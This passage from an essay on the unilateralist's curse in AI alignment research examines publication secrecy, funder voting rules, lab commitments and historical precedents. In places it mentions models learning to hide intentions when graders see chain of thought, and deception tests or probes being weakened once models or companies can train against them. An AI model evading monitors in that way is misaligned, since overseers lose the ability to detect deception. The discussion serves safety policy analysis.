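People will also hesitate to consult a colleague who may repeat what they say. In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis proposed on LessWrong that a researcher who heard an idea only from other alignment researchers shouldn't pass it on if it would be dangerous under someone else's view of AI risk, even if she disagrees with that view. This would let people with different threat models talk more freely. One critic called it a terrible policy because it would stop him from discussing Alice's work if Bob, who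 had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous. He was willing to keep a secret if the person who told him asked him to.

The critic's version, in which the person who shares an idea sets the terms, is more practical. Only that person's caution applies, and the listener knows what she has promised. Ruthenis's rule gives a veto to everybody whose view counts, and some people think almost any insight about AI is dangerous. If each of twenty colleagues has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting to an idea, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will object.

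### Circulating a result in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that interpretability researchers choose how widely to release each result. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, their discussion began partly because people worried about H3, a language-model design whose creators had cited work on induction heads.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe four audiences. The smallest is a few trusted people, who receive a private document and agree not to pass it on. The second is readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which are open to anyone but have an unusually high share of readers who care about alignment. A preprint reaches academics, and a paper at a major conference reaches a larger and more mixed group. Hobbhahn and Chan would publish a result widely if it had little use for capabilities, but would at first show a result with a lot of potential to advance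 capabilities only to the smallest group.

They give some guidance on telling the two apart. Finding another *circuit*, a set of connected parts in a network that do a particular job, carries very little risk if researchers already know of similar ones. Tools for detecting something in a model, such as probes, also seem fairly safe. A fundamental discovery about how networks work is riskier because it may change how people design or train them. The form of the discovery matters too. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, an effect called *superposition*. A method that only separates those concepts in a finished model is less likely to help engineers than a design insight that reveals them everywhere.

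Restricting the audience may do little harm to alignment research at first, since most of the direct benefit comes from a small community working on similar problems. The other benefits of publication take longer to appear. Newcomers find the field through public papers, academics need publications for their careers, and strangers point out errors. Authors who expect criticism also tend to check their work more carefully.

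Researchers also have reason to restrict some results that would never make a model more capable. A company that reads exactly how a test for deception works may train its models against it and so weaken the test, as can happen with probes. Future models may also read the description. A group might therefore publish the evidence that its test works but keep some of the test cases private.

The audiences on the list are hard to keep apart. Nanda's research on *grokking*, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, circulated widely among academics after a series of Twitter posts about it. The scheme also relies on the author to judge the danger. An author who greatly underestimates it will post the result publicly immediately, so the most optimistic actor can follow the scheme in good faith and still decide for everyone that the result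 is released. It would help if someone else chose the first audience and the author accepted the choice.

Staged circulation at least lets outsiders check the work eventually, but its first readers are mostly friends and established colleagues. If they share the author's threat model, as they often will, an error they miss may later seem more credible because several respected people have already read the work.

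### A network closed to outsiders

Nate Soares wanted his closed community of interpretability researchers to span several organisations, and every member to promise not to use its findings to advance capabilities. In 2023 he thought the field was probably not yet close to dangerous insights, and that closing it would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter for alignment, researchers would first come across serious improvements in capabilities. They would need to be working in private by then.

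If a field waits for its first dangerous discovery before restricting who sees its results, it may already have published most of the steps towards that discovery. But restricting access earlier means losing recruits and criticism because of a danger that may be years away. Lucius Bushnaq wanted researchers to start building the necessary trust early, perhaps through confidentiality promises based on honour rather than law, because there would be less time to do so later.

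Nobody in the debate had a detailed plan. When a reader asked one supporter of secrecy how it would work beyond a single organisation, the supporter replied that they mostly did mean a single research group, because they had no better idea. They then suggested a website where authors would choose their readers, and those readers would promise in legal documents not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but they couldn't picture it succeeding.

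Even honest members may find the promise difficult to keep. Some interpretability researchers work for companies that build the most advanced models. A researcher who learns through the network how to make training cheaper can't forget it when a colleague asks for help, and her employer may own whatever she works out. Stephen Casper has suggested that people doing risky research should have no financial stake in its outcome, but this would exclude many of the researchers best placed to join the network.

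A network also restrains only its own members. Suppose ten groups independently discover a result whose publication would be worth −1. If each acts alone, the chance that somebody publishes is 82 percent. If eight join a network and accept its majority vote while two stay outside, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost all of it due to the two outsiders. But groups that see little danger in publishing have the least reason to join. If the outsiders overestimate the value of publication by half a unit on average, the chance is 52 percent, even though the eight members have given up a good deal of freedom.

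Members of the network can still correct one another, unlike researchers who keep their work entirely to themselves. It is less clear whether outsiders could trust the findings, since they would not see the experiments or the criticism.

### Comparing a result with the rest of the field's

None of these arrangements settles which results are dangerous enough to restrict. Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to decide this alone, and called for common guidelines on what to publish and what to do with the rest. Kosoy argued that groups should publish most results during a middle period, when none of them is likely to reach safe AGI by itself. In a final period, when one group might do so, that group has more reason to keep its results secret.

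Kosoy and a critic disagreed about who should write the guidelines. The critic wanted AI researchers outside alignment to be involved, since their work was at issue and rules imposed from outside would make them defensive. Kosoy wanted rules for alignment researchers, and replied that the wider AI community was precisely the group to keep results from. Alignment researchers may agree on guidelines sooner if they leave everyone else out, but those guidelines won't restrain anyone outside alignment who makes the same discovery.

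One proposed rule treats progress as a race. AI becomes dangerous once capabilities reach some threshold, and safe once alignment reaches another, and nobody knows where either threshold lies. A new result adds a to alignment and c to capabilities. The rest of the field adds A and C a year. Publishing the result brings the alignment threshold forward by a/A years and the capabilities threshold forward by c/C years. It helps if the first number is larger, which is the same as saying that

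a / c > A / C

A researcher should publish a result if its ratio of alignment value to capabilities value is higher than the field's. If the field adds 1 unit of alignment and 10 of capabilities a year, its ratio is 0.1. A result that adds 0.2 to alignment and 1 to capabilities has a ratio of 0.2. Publishing it brings alignment forward by about 2.4 months and capabilities by 1.2, so alignment gains 1.2 months on capabilities. The researcher should therefore publish, even though the result adds five times as much to capabilities as to alignment.

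A safety result that also helps capabilities can still be worth publishing, and a simple rule is to publish it if its ratio of alignment to capabilities progress is higher than the rest of the field's. But this rule gives the wrong answer when one group does a large share of the alignment work. Suppose the rest of the field adds 1 unit of alignment and 10 of capabilities each year, a ratio of 0.1, and one group adds another unit of alignment and nothing to capabilities. The group then finds a result that would add 0.15 to alignment and 1 to capabilities. Its ratio is 0.15, so under the rule the group should publish. But the group's own work has already doubled the pace of alignment, so publishing would bring alignment forward by only 0.9 months and capabilities by 1.2, and the group should hold back. To apply the rule properly, the group has to include its own future publications in the comparison,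 even though it is still deciding what to publish.

If the field is on course to fail and progress is partly random, a result that only matches the field's average ratio does harm, because it leaves less time for an unexpected breakthrough that might change the course. A result therefore needs a higher ratio than the field's average, but nobody can calculate how much higher.

The most serious objection is that publishing a result could do harm even if it doesn't help capabilities at all. A partial solution to alignment might stop a model from misunderstanding its instructions but not from deceiving its developers. The rule favours publishing this result because it helps only alignment, but companies could mistake it for a complete solution and deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. A defender of openness replied that the author can publish the solution together with its flaws,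 and that leading companies would probably build the systems anyway. Keeping partial solutions secret would also mean relying on one group to finish the work without outside criticism. The objector largely agreed, but would sometimes show such a result to five or twenty people first.

The rule's main weakness against the unilateralist's curse is that each researcher estimates the ratio herself, and people with different threat models may disagree even about whether a is positive. The project still goes ahead on the most favourable estimate, and stating that estimate as a number may make it look more objective than it is. The rule would be more useful as a question for a panel, because reviewers who disagree about the ratio can at least find out whether they disagree about a, c, or what the rest of the field will do.

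### What MIRI and Conjecture did

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, went further than any of these proposals. Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

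MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about concepts such as optimisation, and Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance what else that might make possible. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic bounds the error in each result, which makes calculations more reliable but never faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. MIRI should share its insights as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but if they were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

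Soares also argued that secrecy would improve the research. Staff had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through, and these probably included many of the ideas they needed. At closed MIRI retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea and tell their colleagues about it, and would need to consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

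These reports are weak evidence that the research improved, because they come from people who had a stake in the policy, and feeling free to think doesn't show that the work got better. They suggest that fear of spreading an idea can stop researchers from having it, a loss that the basic model of the curse doesn't include. Keeping discussion private may reduce that loss even if most of what people discuss later turns out to be safe to publish.

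Soares expected secrecy to have drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, show donors what their money had achieved, and help people elsewhere working on the same problems. Keeping secrets would also take effort. He thought the loss to other researchers was small, because few of them used what MIRI had already published, such as *logical induction*, a way of assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But if few people used MIRI's results, publishing them could hardly have done much harm either. His case for secrecy therefore depends on the chance that the research would eventually succeed and then matter much more to both alignment and capabilities.

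MIRI's approach was unusual, so few other groups were likely to make the same discoveries. Secrecy was therefore more effective for MIRI than it would be for an interpretability group studying a model that anyone can download. Soares recognised that the longer MIRI kept a result secret, the more likely somebody else was to waste effort rediscovering it. Inside MIRI, secrecy by default also prevented one enthusiastic researcher from deciding for everyone to publish. However, outsiders could not tell whether a secret result was dangerous, brilliant or wrong.

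In July 2022, Conjecture adopted much more detailed rules to prevent leaks of anything that could help train more powerful AI. Each project is secret, private or public. Named individuals may know about a secret project, and chosen groups, such as the whole company or another alignment organisation, may know about a private one. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, serves as coordinator and knows about every project. Anyone can ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Intentional leaks lead to dismissal, including for senior staff.

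Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a secret can become private only if every member of the project and the coordinator agree. It can then become public only if every member agrees again and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company approve. The version on LessWrong suggests Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible reviewers, but the version on the company's own site names none.

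The outside reviewers are the policy's best protection against the curse, because project members chose the work and probably think well of it. Yet Conjecture consults them only after every member has agreed to release the work. A reader objected that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If members judge independently and the project is worth +1, a team of two will agree to release it 71 percent of the time, but a team of ten only 18 percent. In practice colleagues' errors overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but there is still no reason for team size to determine whether the public sees the work.

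Other readers worried about delay. One suggested that outside reviewers should promise an answer within a month, and that the coordinator should respond within hours to requests to share a private project. The same reader thought a second person should know all the secrets, so that the chief executive would have someone to discuss the company's strategy with. A second person could also notice when the coordinator was wrong. The policy specifies who makes each decision but gives little guidance on how to recognise a dangerous idea, so the outcome depends heavily on Leahy's judgment.

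Conjecture also recognised that secrecy is hard on employees. Many were young immigrants whose social life centred on colleagues, and a stressed or isolated person is more likely to reveal something. The company considered giving people some work they could talk about and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project. It also wanted to avoid hiring people who struggled with secrecy. These measures address accidental leaks more than deliberate ones, and the company said the policy wasn't designed to stop spies.

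One reader asked Conjecture to report after six months on how the policy had worked, but noted that secrecy might make the report hard to write. MIRI has the same problem. If a policy prevents a dangerous publication, the people who know what it prevented can't tell others without describing the danger.

### Reviewing work that stays private

Keeping work private also makes mistakes harder to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two interpretability papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. If one group had kept its paper private, nobody outside would have seen a conflict, and the other group's conclusion might have stood. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop common guidelines through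 continuous collaborative review. A closed network could adopt the same guidelines, but it would have fewer people to apply them and fewer independent results to compare.

This matters for the curse because researchers decide whether to publish based partly on what they think a result shows. A group may withhold a method that doesn't work, or release a safety check that it wrongly believes to be reliable. Reviewers may miss either mistake if they consider only whether a paper is dangerous. They also need to check whether the result is true, which takes more time and usually requires seeing more of the secret material.

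Good reviewers are already scarce. *An alignment journal coming soon*, which announces a planned peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, argues that there is too little peer review because reviewers have little incentive to do it. Reviewing for hazards is likely to be even less rewarding, because a reviewer may share the blame for approving a harmful paper but can't tell anyone about stopping one. A researcher with an urgent question may therefore find that only her friends are willing to answer quickly.

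## Funders and laboratories as gatekeepers

Reviewers can only advise a researcher to hold back, but a funder can refuse to pay for her project, and the laboratory that employs her can deny her computing power or forbid her to publish. If twenty researchers independently think of the same project, which is worth −1, and each of them can start it alone, somebody does so 97 percent of the time. The chance falls to 16 percent if all twenty need a grant from the same fund and one official there makes a single decision for all of them.

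Gatekeeping works only for projects that need something the gatekeeper controls. A funder can do little to stop a salaried researcher from posting an essay, and a laboratory cannot stop a stranger from experimenting on a downloaded model. Both have much more influence over a project that needs two years of salaries or access to an unreleased system.

### How many approvals to require

A fund or laboratory that uses several reviewers has to decide how many of them must approve a project. The table shows the chance that a project passes when there are five independent reviewers. Their errors are standard normal, as before, and each approves any project they estimate to be worth more than zero.

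| Rule | Project worth −1 passes | Project worth +1 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Two approvals | 18% | 99.7% |
| Majority (three approvals) | 3% | 97% |
| Four approvals | 0.3% | 82% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 42% |
| Average estimate above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Requiring a majority instead of a single approval stops most of the harmful projects and loses only 3 percent of the good ones. Requiring unanimity stops nearly all the remaining harmful projects but loses more than half of the good ones. In the five-actor model of Bostrom and colleagues, a majority vote does almost as well as someone who knew every project's true value. The vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one badly mistaken estimate can't get a project approved. Averaging the estimates uses more of their information and does slightly better in this model, but one reviewer with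 an extreme opinion can swing the average.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two extremes in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a polyarchy one approval is enough, while in a hierarchy a project needs approval at every level. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so which does better depends on the mix of proposed projects. They also found that each person should apply a stricter standard in a polyarchy, since nobody will check what she accepts and a colleague may still take up what she rejects.

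If good proposals are all worth +1 and harmful ones −1, majority voting gives the best average result of the five rules that count approvals whenever between 16 and 84 percent of the proposals are good. Requiring a single approval is best only if more than 99 percent are good, and requiring unanimity only if fewer than 1 percent are. People who disagree about how often alignment research backfires can therefore agree on majority voting, unless one side is close to certain.

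### When there are several gatekeepers

A researcher whose application fails can apply elsewhere. If five funds each have a panel of five that decides by majority, each panel approves a project worth −1 only 3 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five funds pays for it is 15 percent, and with twenty funds it is 47 percent. Good panels reduce the curse but don't remove it, because any one fund can still go ahead when the others refuse. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem with national laws. If scientists everywhere defer to national law, the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it, and in practice decides for the others.

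Funds that consider a project later also choose from a worse pool. Suppose half of all proposals are worth +1 and half −1, and the first fund, deciding by majority, approves a group of projects of which 97 percent are good. A second fund, with an equally competent panel, then considers only the proposals the first rejected. Nearly all of these are harmful. The second panel approves 3 percent of the harmful proposals and 97 percent of the few good ones. These two groups are the same size, so half of what the second fund supports is harmful, although its panel is no worse than the first. A donor who sets out to support projects that others have rejected should want to know why.

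Having several gatekeepers can also help. If each of the five funds requires a unanimous vote, each rejects most projects worth +1, but such a project has a 94 percent chance of approval from at least one fund. A project worth −1 has only a 0.05 percent chance. This arrangement stops far more harmful projects than a single majority panel does, and loses only slightly more good ones. Both figures depend on the 25 reviewers making independent errors. Funds that share advisers or a threat model will tend to reject the same good projects, so applying to all five will help much less.

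In practice, the money is unevenly divided. Coefficient Giving, which was Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. If a project is too expensive for anyone else, Coefficient Giving's staff in effect decide alone whether to fund it. That removes the curse, but no other funder can make up for their mistakes. A refusal matters less to someone who needs a year's salary, because several smaller funders could pay it.

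### Funding what one evaluator strongly favours

One of these smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has published a good deal about how it decides. It advises funders, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which classified the 89 recommended organisations, puts AI's share of the funding at 86 percent.

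The fund allocates money through a procedure called the S-Process rather than by vote. Twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, each state how much good every further dollar would do at each organisation, and revise their figures as they discuss the applications. Tallinn likewise states how much he values each further dollar that each Recommender directs. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described, an algorithm then had the Recommenders take turns assigning money, each time to whatever that Recommender valued most. A Recommender who strongly favours a project can therefore fund it from her own share without persuading anyone else.

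The Survival and Flourishing Fund intentionally uses a process that generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it says the recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion. This is close to a rule that one approval is enough. But a Recommender who spends money on one project has less for the others, so a mildly favourable opinion usually won't be enough. If twelve evaluators each supported anything they thought better than nothing, a project worth −1 would get money 87 percent of the time. If each supported only projects they estimated at more than +1, the figure would be 24 percent. A limited budget therefore gives some of the protection that an individual researcher gets from setting a higher threshold for acting.

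In 2025, three of the twelve Recommenders, who sat on a panel concerned with freedom, supplied nearly all the money recommended for two organisations. MIRI got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from them, and PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's valuations, directed about a tenth of the money in the round and gave nothing to either organisation. An evaluator who considers a project good but not among the best will also give it nothing, so the other Recommenders didn't necessarily think the two organisations harmful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports a similar share for the simulated average, $1.69 million of $19.01 million.

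The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has changed what Recommenders can do about a grant they think is harmful. In the first round of 2020, they voted unanimously to remove a veto from the process, according to the fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* records that each Recommender had a veto in the next round. This veto only kept an organisation off the published list of endorsements, and donors could still fund the organisation. In more recent rounds, a Recommender who objects can have the grant marked as controversial. In 2025, at least two Recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommendation stayed on the list. Marking a grant as controversial warns other donors but doesn't stop the grant or prevent harm from the funded project.

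Most applications also have to pass an earlier screening stage. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that about 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve a fast grant without anyone else's agreement. An organisation needs such a grant to be sure that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders will consider it, and the fund says that more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. If all 40 Speculators read every application and approved anything they thought beneficial, at least one would approve a project worth −2 60 percent of the time. The real chance is surely lower, since their budgets are limited and few of them can read everything. Still, this stage is better at excluding projects that nobody likes than projects that people disagree about, with some expecting benefit and others harm.

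The donor can also act outside the process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that in 2023 Tallinn gave $1,000,000 to a research group at MIT before the round had finished, and that the S-Process then recommended $223,000. He was entitled to do this because the Recommenders only advise him. Even a carefully designed voting rule does not restrain someone who can pay for the project directly.

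Funders also influence whether finished work is released. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees by default to release their intellectual property under open licences, with exceptions where openness would defeat the work's purpose, as with designs for parts that reveal tampering. One funder's decision therefore favours release across all its grantees' projects. A grantee who wants to keep a result private may have to ask for an exception and explain why the result is dangerous. A more neutral condition would postpone the decision about publication until somebody had seen the result.

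### Funds that average their evaluators' scores

Other funds give more weight to objections. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one manager assesses an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5, according to *Our grantmaking process*. The other managers can then read the application and assessment and add their scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, and other reviewers then check it further. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future, has used the same rule and raised its threshold over time to 2.9. Its managers had earlier voted independently and also tried to reach consensus through discussion, as they explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019).

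Because the scale includes negative scores, a manager who thinks a project is harmful can do more than withhold support. With five managers and a threshold of 2.9, a single −5 defeats a project unless the other four all give it +5 or very close to it. Three scores of +5 and two of −1 average only 2.6, so a project can fail even when a majority gives it the highest score. When managers disagree about whether a project helps or harms, an average with a high threshold works more like a veto than a majority vote. A project with one passionate supporter and several doubters could get money through the S-Process but would have almost no chance here.

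The managers' scores are not fully independent, because those who score later have read the first manager's assessment and may repeat its mistakes. If half of the variance in five managers' errors has a common source, and they approve anything with an average estimate above zero, a project worth −1 passes 10 percent of the time instead of 1.3 percent. Asking everyone for a provisional score before showing them the assessment would reduce this problem. Participation also matters, because if only one colleague scores an application, two people have made the decision, and the colleague may have read it because the subject already appealed to her.

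The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also worries about safety-washing, meaning work that makes dangerous AI look safe and leaves people complacent. A project can do this without making any system more capable, so a fund that looked only for capabilities externalities would miss it. Similarly, a rule that compares progress in alignment and capabilities can miss the harm of a partial solution.

### What funders tell one another

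If every fund knew what the others had concluded, later funds could take earlier rejections into account when judging a project. Suppose five funds, each with one official, assess projects from a pool in which good and harmful projects, worth +1 and −1, are equally common. Four officials reject a project on its merits and the fifth likes it. If they judged independently, the odds are about 149 to 1 that the project is harmful, and the fifth should decline it despite her own opinion.

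Funders exchange information, but mostly about what is worth supporting. In 2023 many applicants to the S-Process had also applied to another programme, Lightspeed Grants, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund waited for Lightspeed to set its amounts before setting its own, to avoid giving anyone too much. The fund published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) to show what its Recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $15 million, in the hope that other donors would provide money. It may also pass an application to funders who might be interested, but it does not share its evaluations more widely without the applicant's permission.

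This kind of exchange can make the curse slightly worse. Donors who might add money hear that one fund is enthusiastic, while a fund's reasons for refusing often stay private. Refusals would be more useful if funders recorded their reasons. A fund may reject a project because it has run out of money or doubts the applicant's competence, and neither reason implies that the project would do harm if someone competent ran it. If the evaluators did expect harm, a short note explaining how they thought it would happen would let the next fund check that concern.

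Such notes would also spread mistakes. If four funds decline because they have read the first fund's note, their refusals reflect only one independent judgment. Each fund could avoid this by completing its own assessment before reading the others' notes. Applicants would need a chance to reply, because a note might describe a plan they have since changed.

### Paying for success afterwards

Some donors prefer *retroactive funding*, in which they pay for work that has already turned out well. Investors can pay for the work at the start and hope to sell the donor their share of the credit later. The donor can then judge the project using evidence that nobody had when it began, and investors who are good at spotting valuable work end up with more money to invest.

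The donor pays for good results but can't charge anyone for bad ones, so an investor can profit from a project she knows is harmful on average. Suppose a project costs $300,000 and has a 40 percent chance of doing good that a donor values at $1 million, and a 60 percent chance of doing an equal amount of harm. On average it does $200,000 worth of harm, even before counting its cost. But an investor who expects $1 million for success and nothing for failure can expect to receive $400,000, a profit of $100,000. Where investors do care about the world, the curse adds to the problem, because the investor least worried about the harm will be the first to pay.

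The blog Astral Codex Ten planned to offer "impact shares" in projects that its own grant programme had turned down, according to an announcement reproduced in *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a page from an index of the blog. It had lined up five potential buyers, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and any profits were to go to charity. To sell the shares, an investor needs only one buyer to regard the project as a success, so having five buyers recreates the curse in hindsight. Better evidence reduces this risk. If hindsight halves the errors the buyers would have made at the start, the chance that at least one of them mistakes a project worth −1 for a good one falls from 58 to 11 percent.

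Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund work under a milder version of the same incentive. In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. Recommenders in the next round judge that grant to be as valuable as $33,000 spent on the best available opportunity. The fund multiplies this figure by three, because Tallinn wants the programme to grow, and adds the resulting $99,000 to Alice's remaining $150,000. She can now approve grants worth $249,000.

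The published rules don't mention negative settlements. If Alice's grant turns out to be harmful, she loses the $50,000 she spent and some of her reputation, but her budget suffers no more than if the grant had achieved nothing. Suppose she could instead make a grant with an 80 percent chance of scoring $45,000 and a 20 percent chance of doing serious damage and scoring nothing. Its expected score is $36,000, so on average it would increase her budget more than the safe grant would. The incentive to take that risk is still weak, because Alice never receives the money herself and the Recommenders usually score a grant within months, when they are still judging its promise more than its results.

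Donors could reward projects according to their expected value when they began. The $300,000 project would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, because it was a bad bet. Donors would have to estimate how likely the harm had looked at the time, which is difficult once everybody knows that it didn't happen. In alignment research, the worst effects may also appear long after the donor has paid.

### Laboratories and their commercial interests

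A laboratory controls experiments on its own models and usually has a say in what its staff publish. If it has a review committee, the committee decides whether to publish a result, a decision that hundreds of employees might otherwise each make alone. Conjecture's procedures are an unusually strict example.

Unlike a charitable fund, a company gains or loses money from the decision. It may therefore be too willing to try a doubtful training technique that could improve its product, and too reluctant to share a useful safety tool that could help a rival. It also has a reason to hold back results that make its models look dangerous, so its silence is weaker evidence of an information hazard than a refusal by reviewers who have nothing to gain.

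A panel corrects a shared commercial interest less well than it corrects random mistakes. Suppose five reviewers at a company all overestimate the value of a profitable method by half a unit, on top of their random errors. A majority of them will then approve a method worth −1 in 17 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent if their errors were only random. If five companies each have such a panel, the chance that at least one uses the method rises from 15 to 62 percent. Adding employees to each panel would not remove the shared bias. Reviewers whose pay and reputation don't depend on the company could reduce it, provided they see the evidence and the company has promised to accept their verdict.

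Publication review is also weaker if outsiders can repeat the work. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. That June, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, announced he had made his own version and would release it. He decided not to after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he didn't want to set a precedent for overriding another developer's caution. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released a replica. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

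The episode resembles the curse quite closely. Several parties could release roughly the same thing, at least one held back out of concern for the common good, and another then released it. The conversation that persuaded Leahy did not bind anyone outside it. The company's decision still delayed public access by about six months, which could have helped anyone who needed time to prepare. The release did little visible harm, but the episode shows how soon a laboratory can lose control of a decision once others have the skill and computing power to copy its work.

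### Shared commitments on contested methods

Where only a handful of companies can act, they could agree not to use a method until they know more about it. One candidate is letting the graders that score a model during training see its *chain of thought*, the text in which many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text for signs of deception. If the graders see it too, they may reward reasoning that merely looks innocent and so teach the model to hide its intentions, as critics fear will happen with probes. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the automated graders in its reinforcement learning do not see the chain of thought.

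A statement by one company doesn't bind the others, but they learn from it that they would not be alone in holding back. Suppose five companies could each adopt a method worth −1. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one adopts it is 58 percent. If three commit in advance to abstain and keep their word, the chance falls to 29 percent, and if four do, to 16 percent.

The calculation assumes that companies commit before they have formed an opinion. In practice, companies that promise not to use a method often already think it harmful, so their promise changes nothing immediately. It may matter later, when a rival's success tempts them to reconsider. An agreement on procedure could do more, and companies may be more willing to accept it before they know which method it will cover. Each could promise, for instance, to let a joint panel review any training method that might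 damage safety checks.

Outsiders can easily see that a company has published a paper it promised to withhold, but not what its graders read during training. Someone with access to the company's systems therefore needs to check that it keeps its commitments about training. Otherwise, competitors may suspect one another of cheating and give up their own restraint. Companies may also need legal advice, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

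The companies should also agree on how the restriction can end. If all five must consent before any may use a method, one pessimist can block a good one, which a majority vote would usually avoid. The companies could name in advance the evidence that would settle the matter, such as an experiment showing that several other checks still work on models trained with the method. A company that doubts the method would then have a reason to help design the experiment.

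### Journals and the Asilomar moratorium

Scientists have set up gatekeepers for contested research before. In the early 2000s, one study described how to build poliovirus from synthetic material, and another described a genetically altered mousepox virus that overcame resistance in mice. Some people thought the papers could help in developing biological weapons. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, a group of scientific journals then agreed to screen submissions for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice about publishing it. The agreement had no legal force, but it could still reduce the curse because a worried author's colleagues no longer had to rely on her judgment alone.

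Screening by journals works best if they coordinate. Otherwise, an author can submit a harmful paper to one journal after another until one lets it through. Journals can prevent this by rejecting any paper that another has rejected for safety reasons, or by all using the same screening panel.

Alignment researchers depend much less on journals than biologists do. They post results on forums, as preprints or on company websites, often long before any reviewer sees them, and engineers read them there. A journal or conference could reject a paper and deny it prestige, but the information would already be public. The nearest equivalent to a journal editor is whoever must approve a result before it first appears online, usually a research leader or an employer. An agreement among laboratories and research groups to seek outside advice at that point would come closer to the role journals played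 in biology than rejection by a journal or conference would.

In the other precedent, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to suspend experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss their safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the experiments. Bostrom and colleagues treat the episode as a case of scientists creating a procedure for group decisions because none existed.

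The pause was appealing partly because it had a purpose and a foreseeable end. Researchers who expected the work to do good only had to delay it by some months. The conference could also set different precautions for different experiments, so it didn't have to choose between permitting and prohibiting the work. Researchers who disagree about training on model internals could similarly allow it on small models at once, and ask companies not to use it on their most advanced systems until there are agreed tests for hidden deception.

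But the biologists' situation was easier. Few laboratories had the skills to do the work, and many in the United States depended on the same public agency for money. In 1976 that agency, the National Institutes of Health, made compliance with its own guidelines a condition of its grants, so a voluntary agreement gained the support of a powerful funder. The biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. Companies that train advanced AI have investors and competitors, and no single funder could make them stop.

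The hazards differed too. Participants at Asilomar mainly feared that an altered organism would escape, and a laboratory can reduce that risk with sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. A company can take similar precautions with a dangerous model by keeping it on isolated computers, but not with a published training method, because other people can use it wherever they like. A temporary pause can therefore give researchers time to agree on how to run a contested experiment, but they still have to decide separately who may see the results.

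## What restraint costs: good projects blocked and independent judgment lost

Anyone who can stop a harmful project can also stop a good one. When several people each have that power, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the original curse "with merely the sign reversed". The probabilities are also the same as in the original case. If five people can each block a project worth +1, and each acts on their own estimate of its value, at least one will block it 58 percent of the time. With twenty people, the figure is 97 percent.

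Blocking a good project is easier to reverse than publishing a harmful result. Nobody can recall a publication, but a researcher can propose a blocked project again next year, when the objector may have changed her mind or moved to another job. Blocking a good project is also harder to recognize as a mistake, because a project that never started leaves almost no evidence for others to study, while a harmful release does. A field can therefore keep blocking good work for years without noticing what it has lost.

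It can also be hard to tell why someone used a veto. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes reflect national interests and others a different estimate of the common good. Similarly, a researcher who objects to a colleague's project may both fear its effects and have a rival project of her own.

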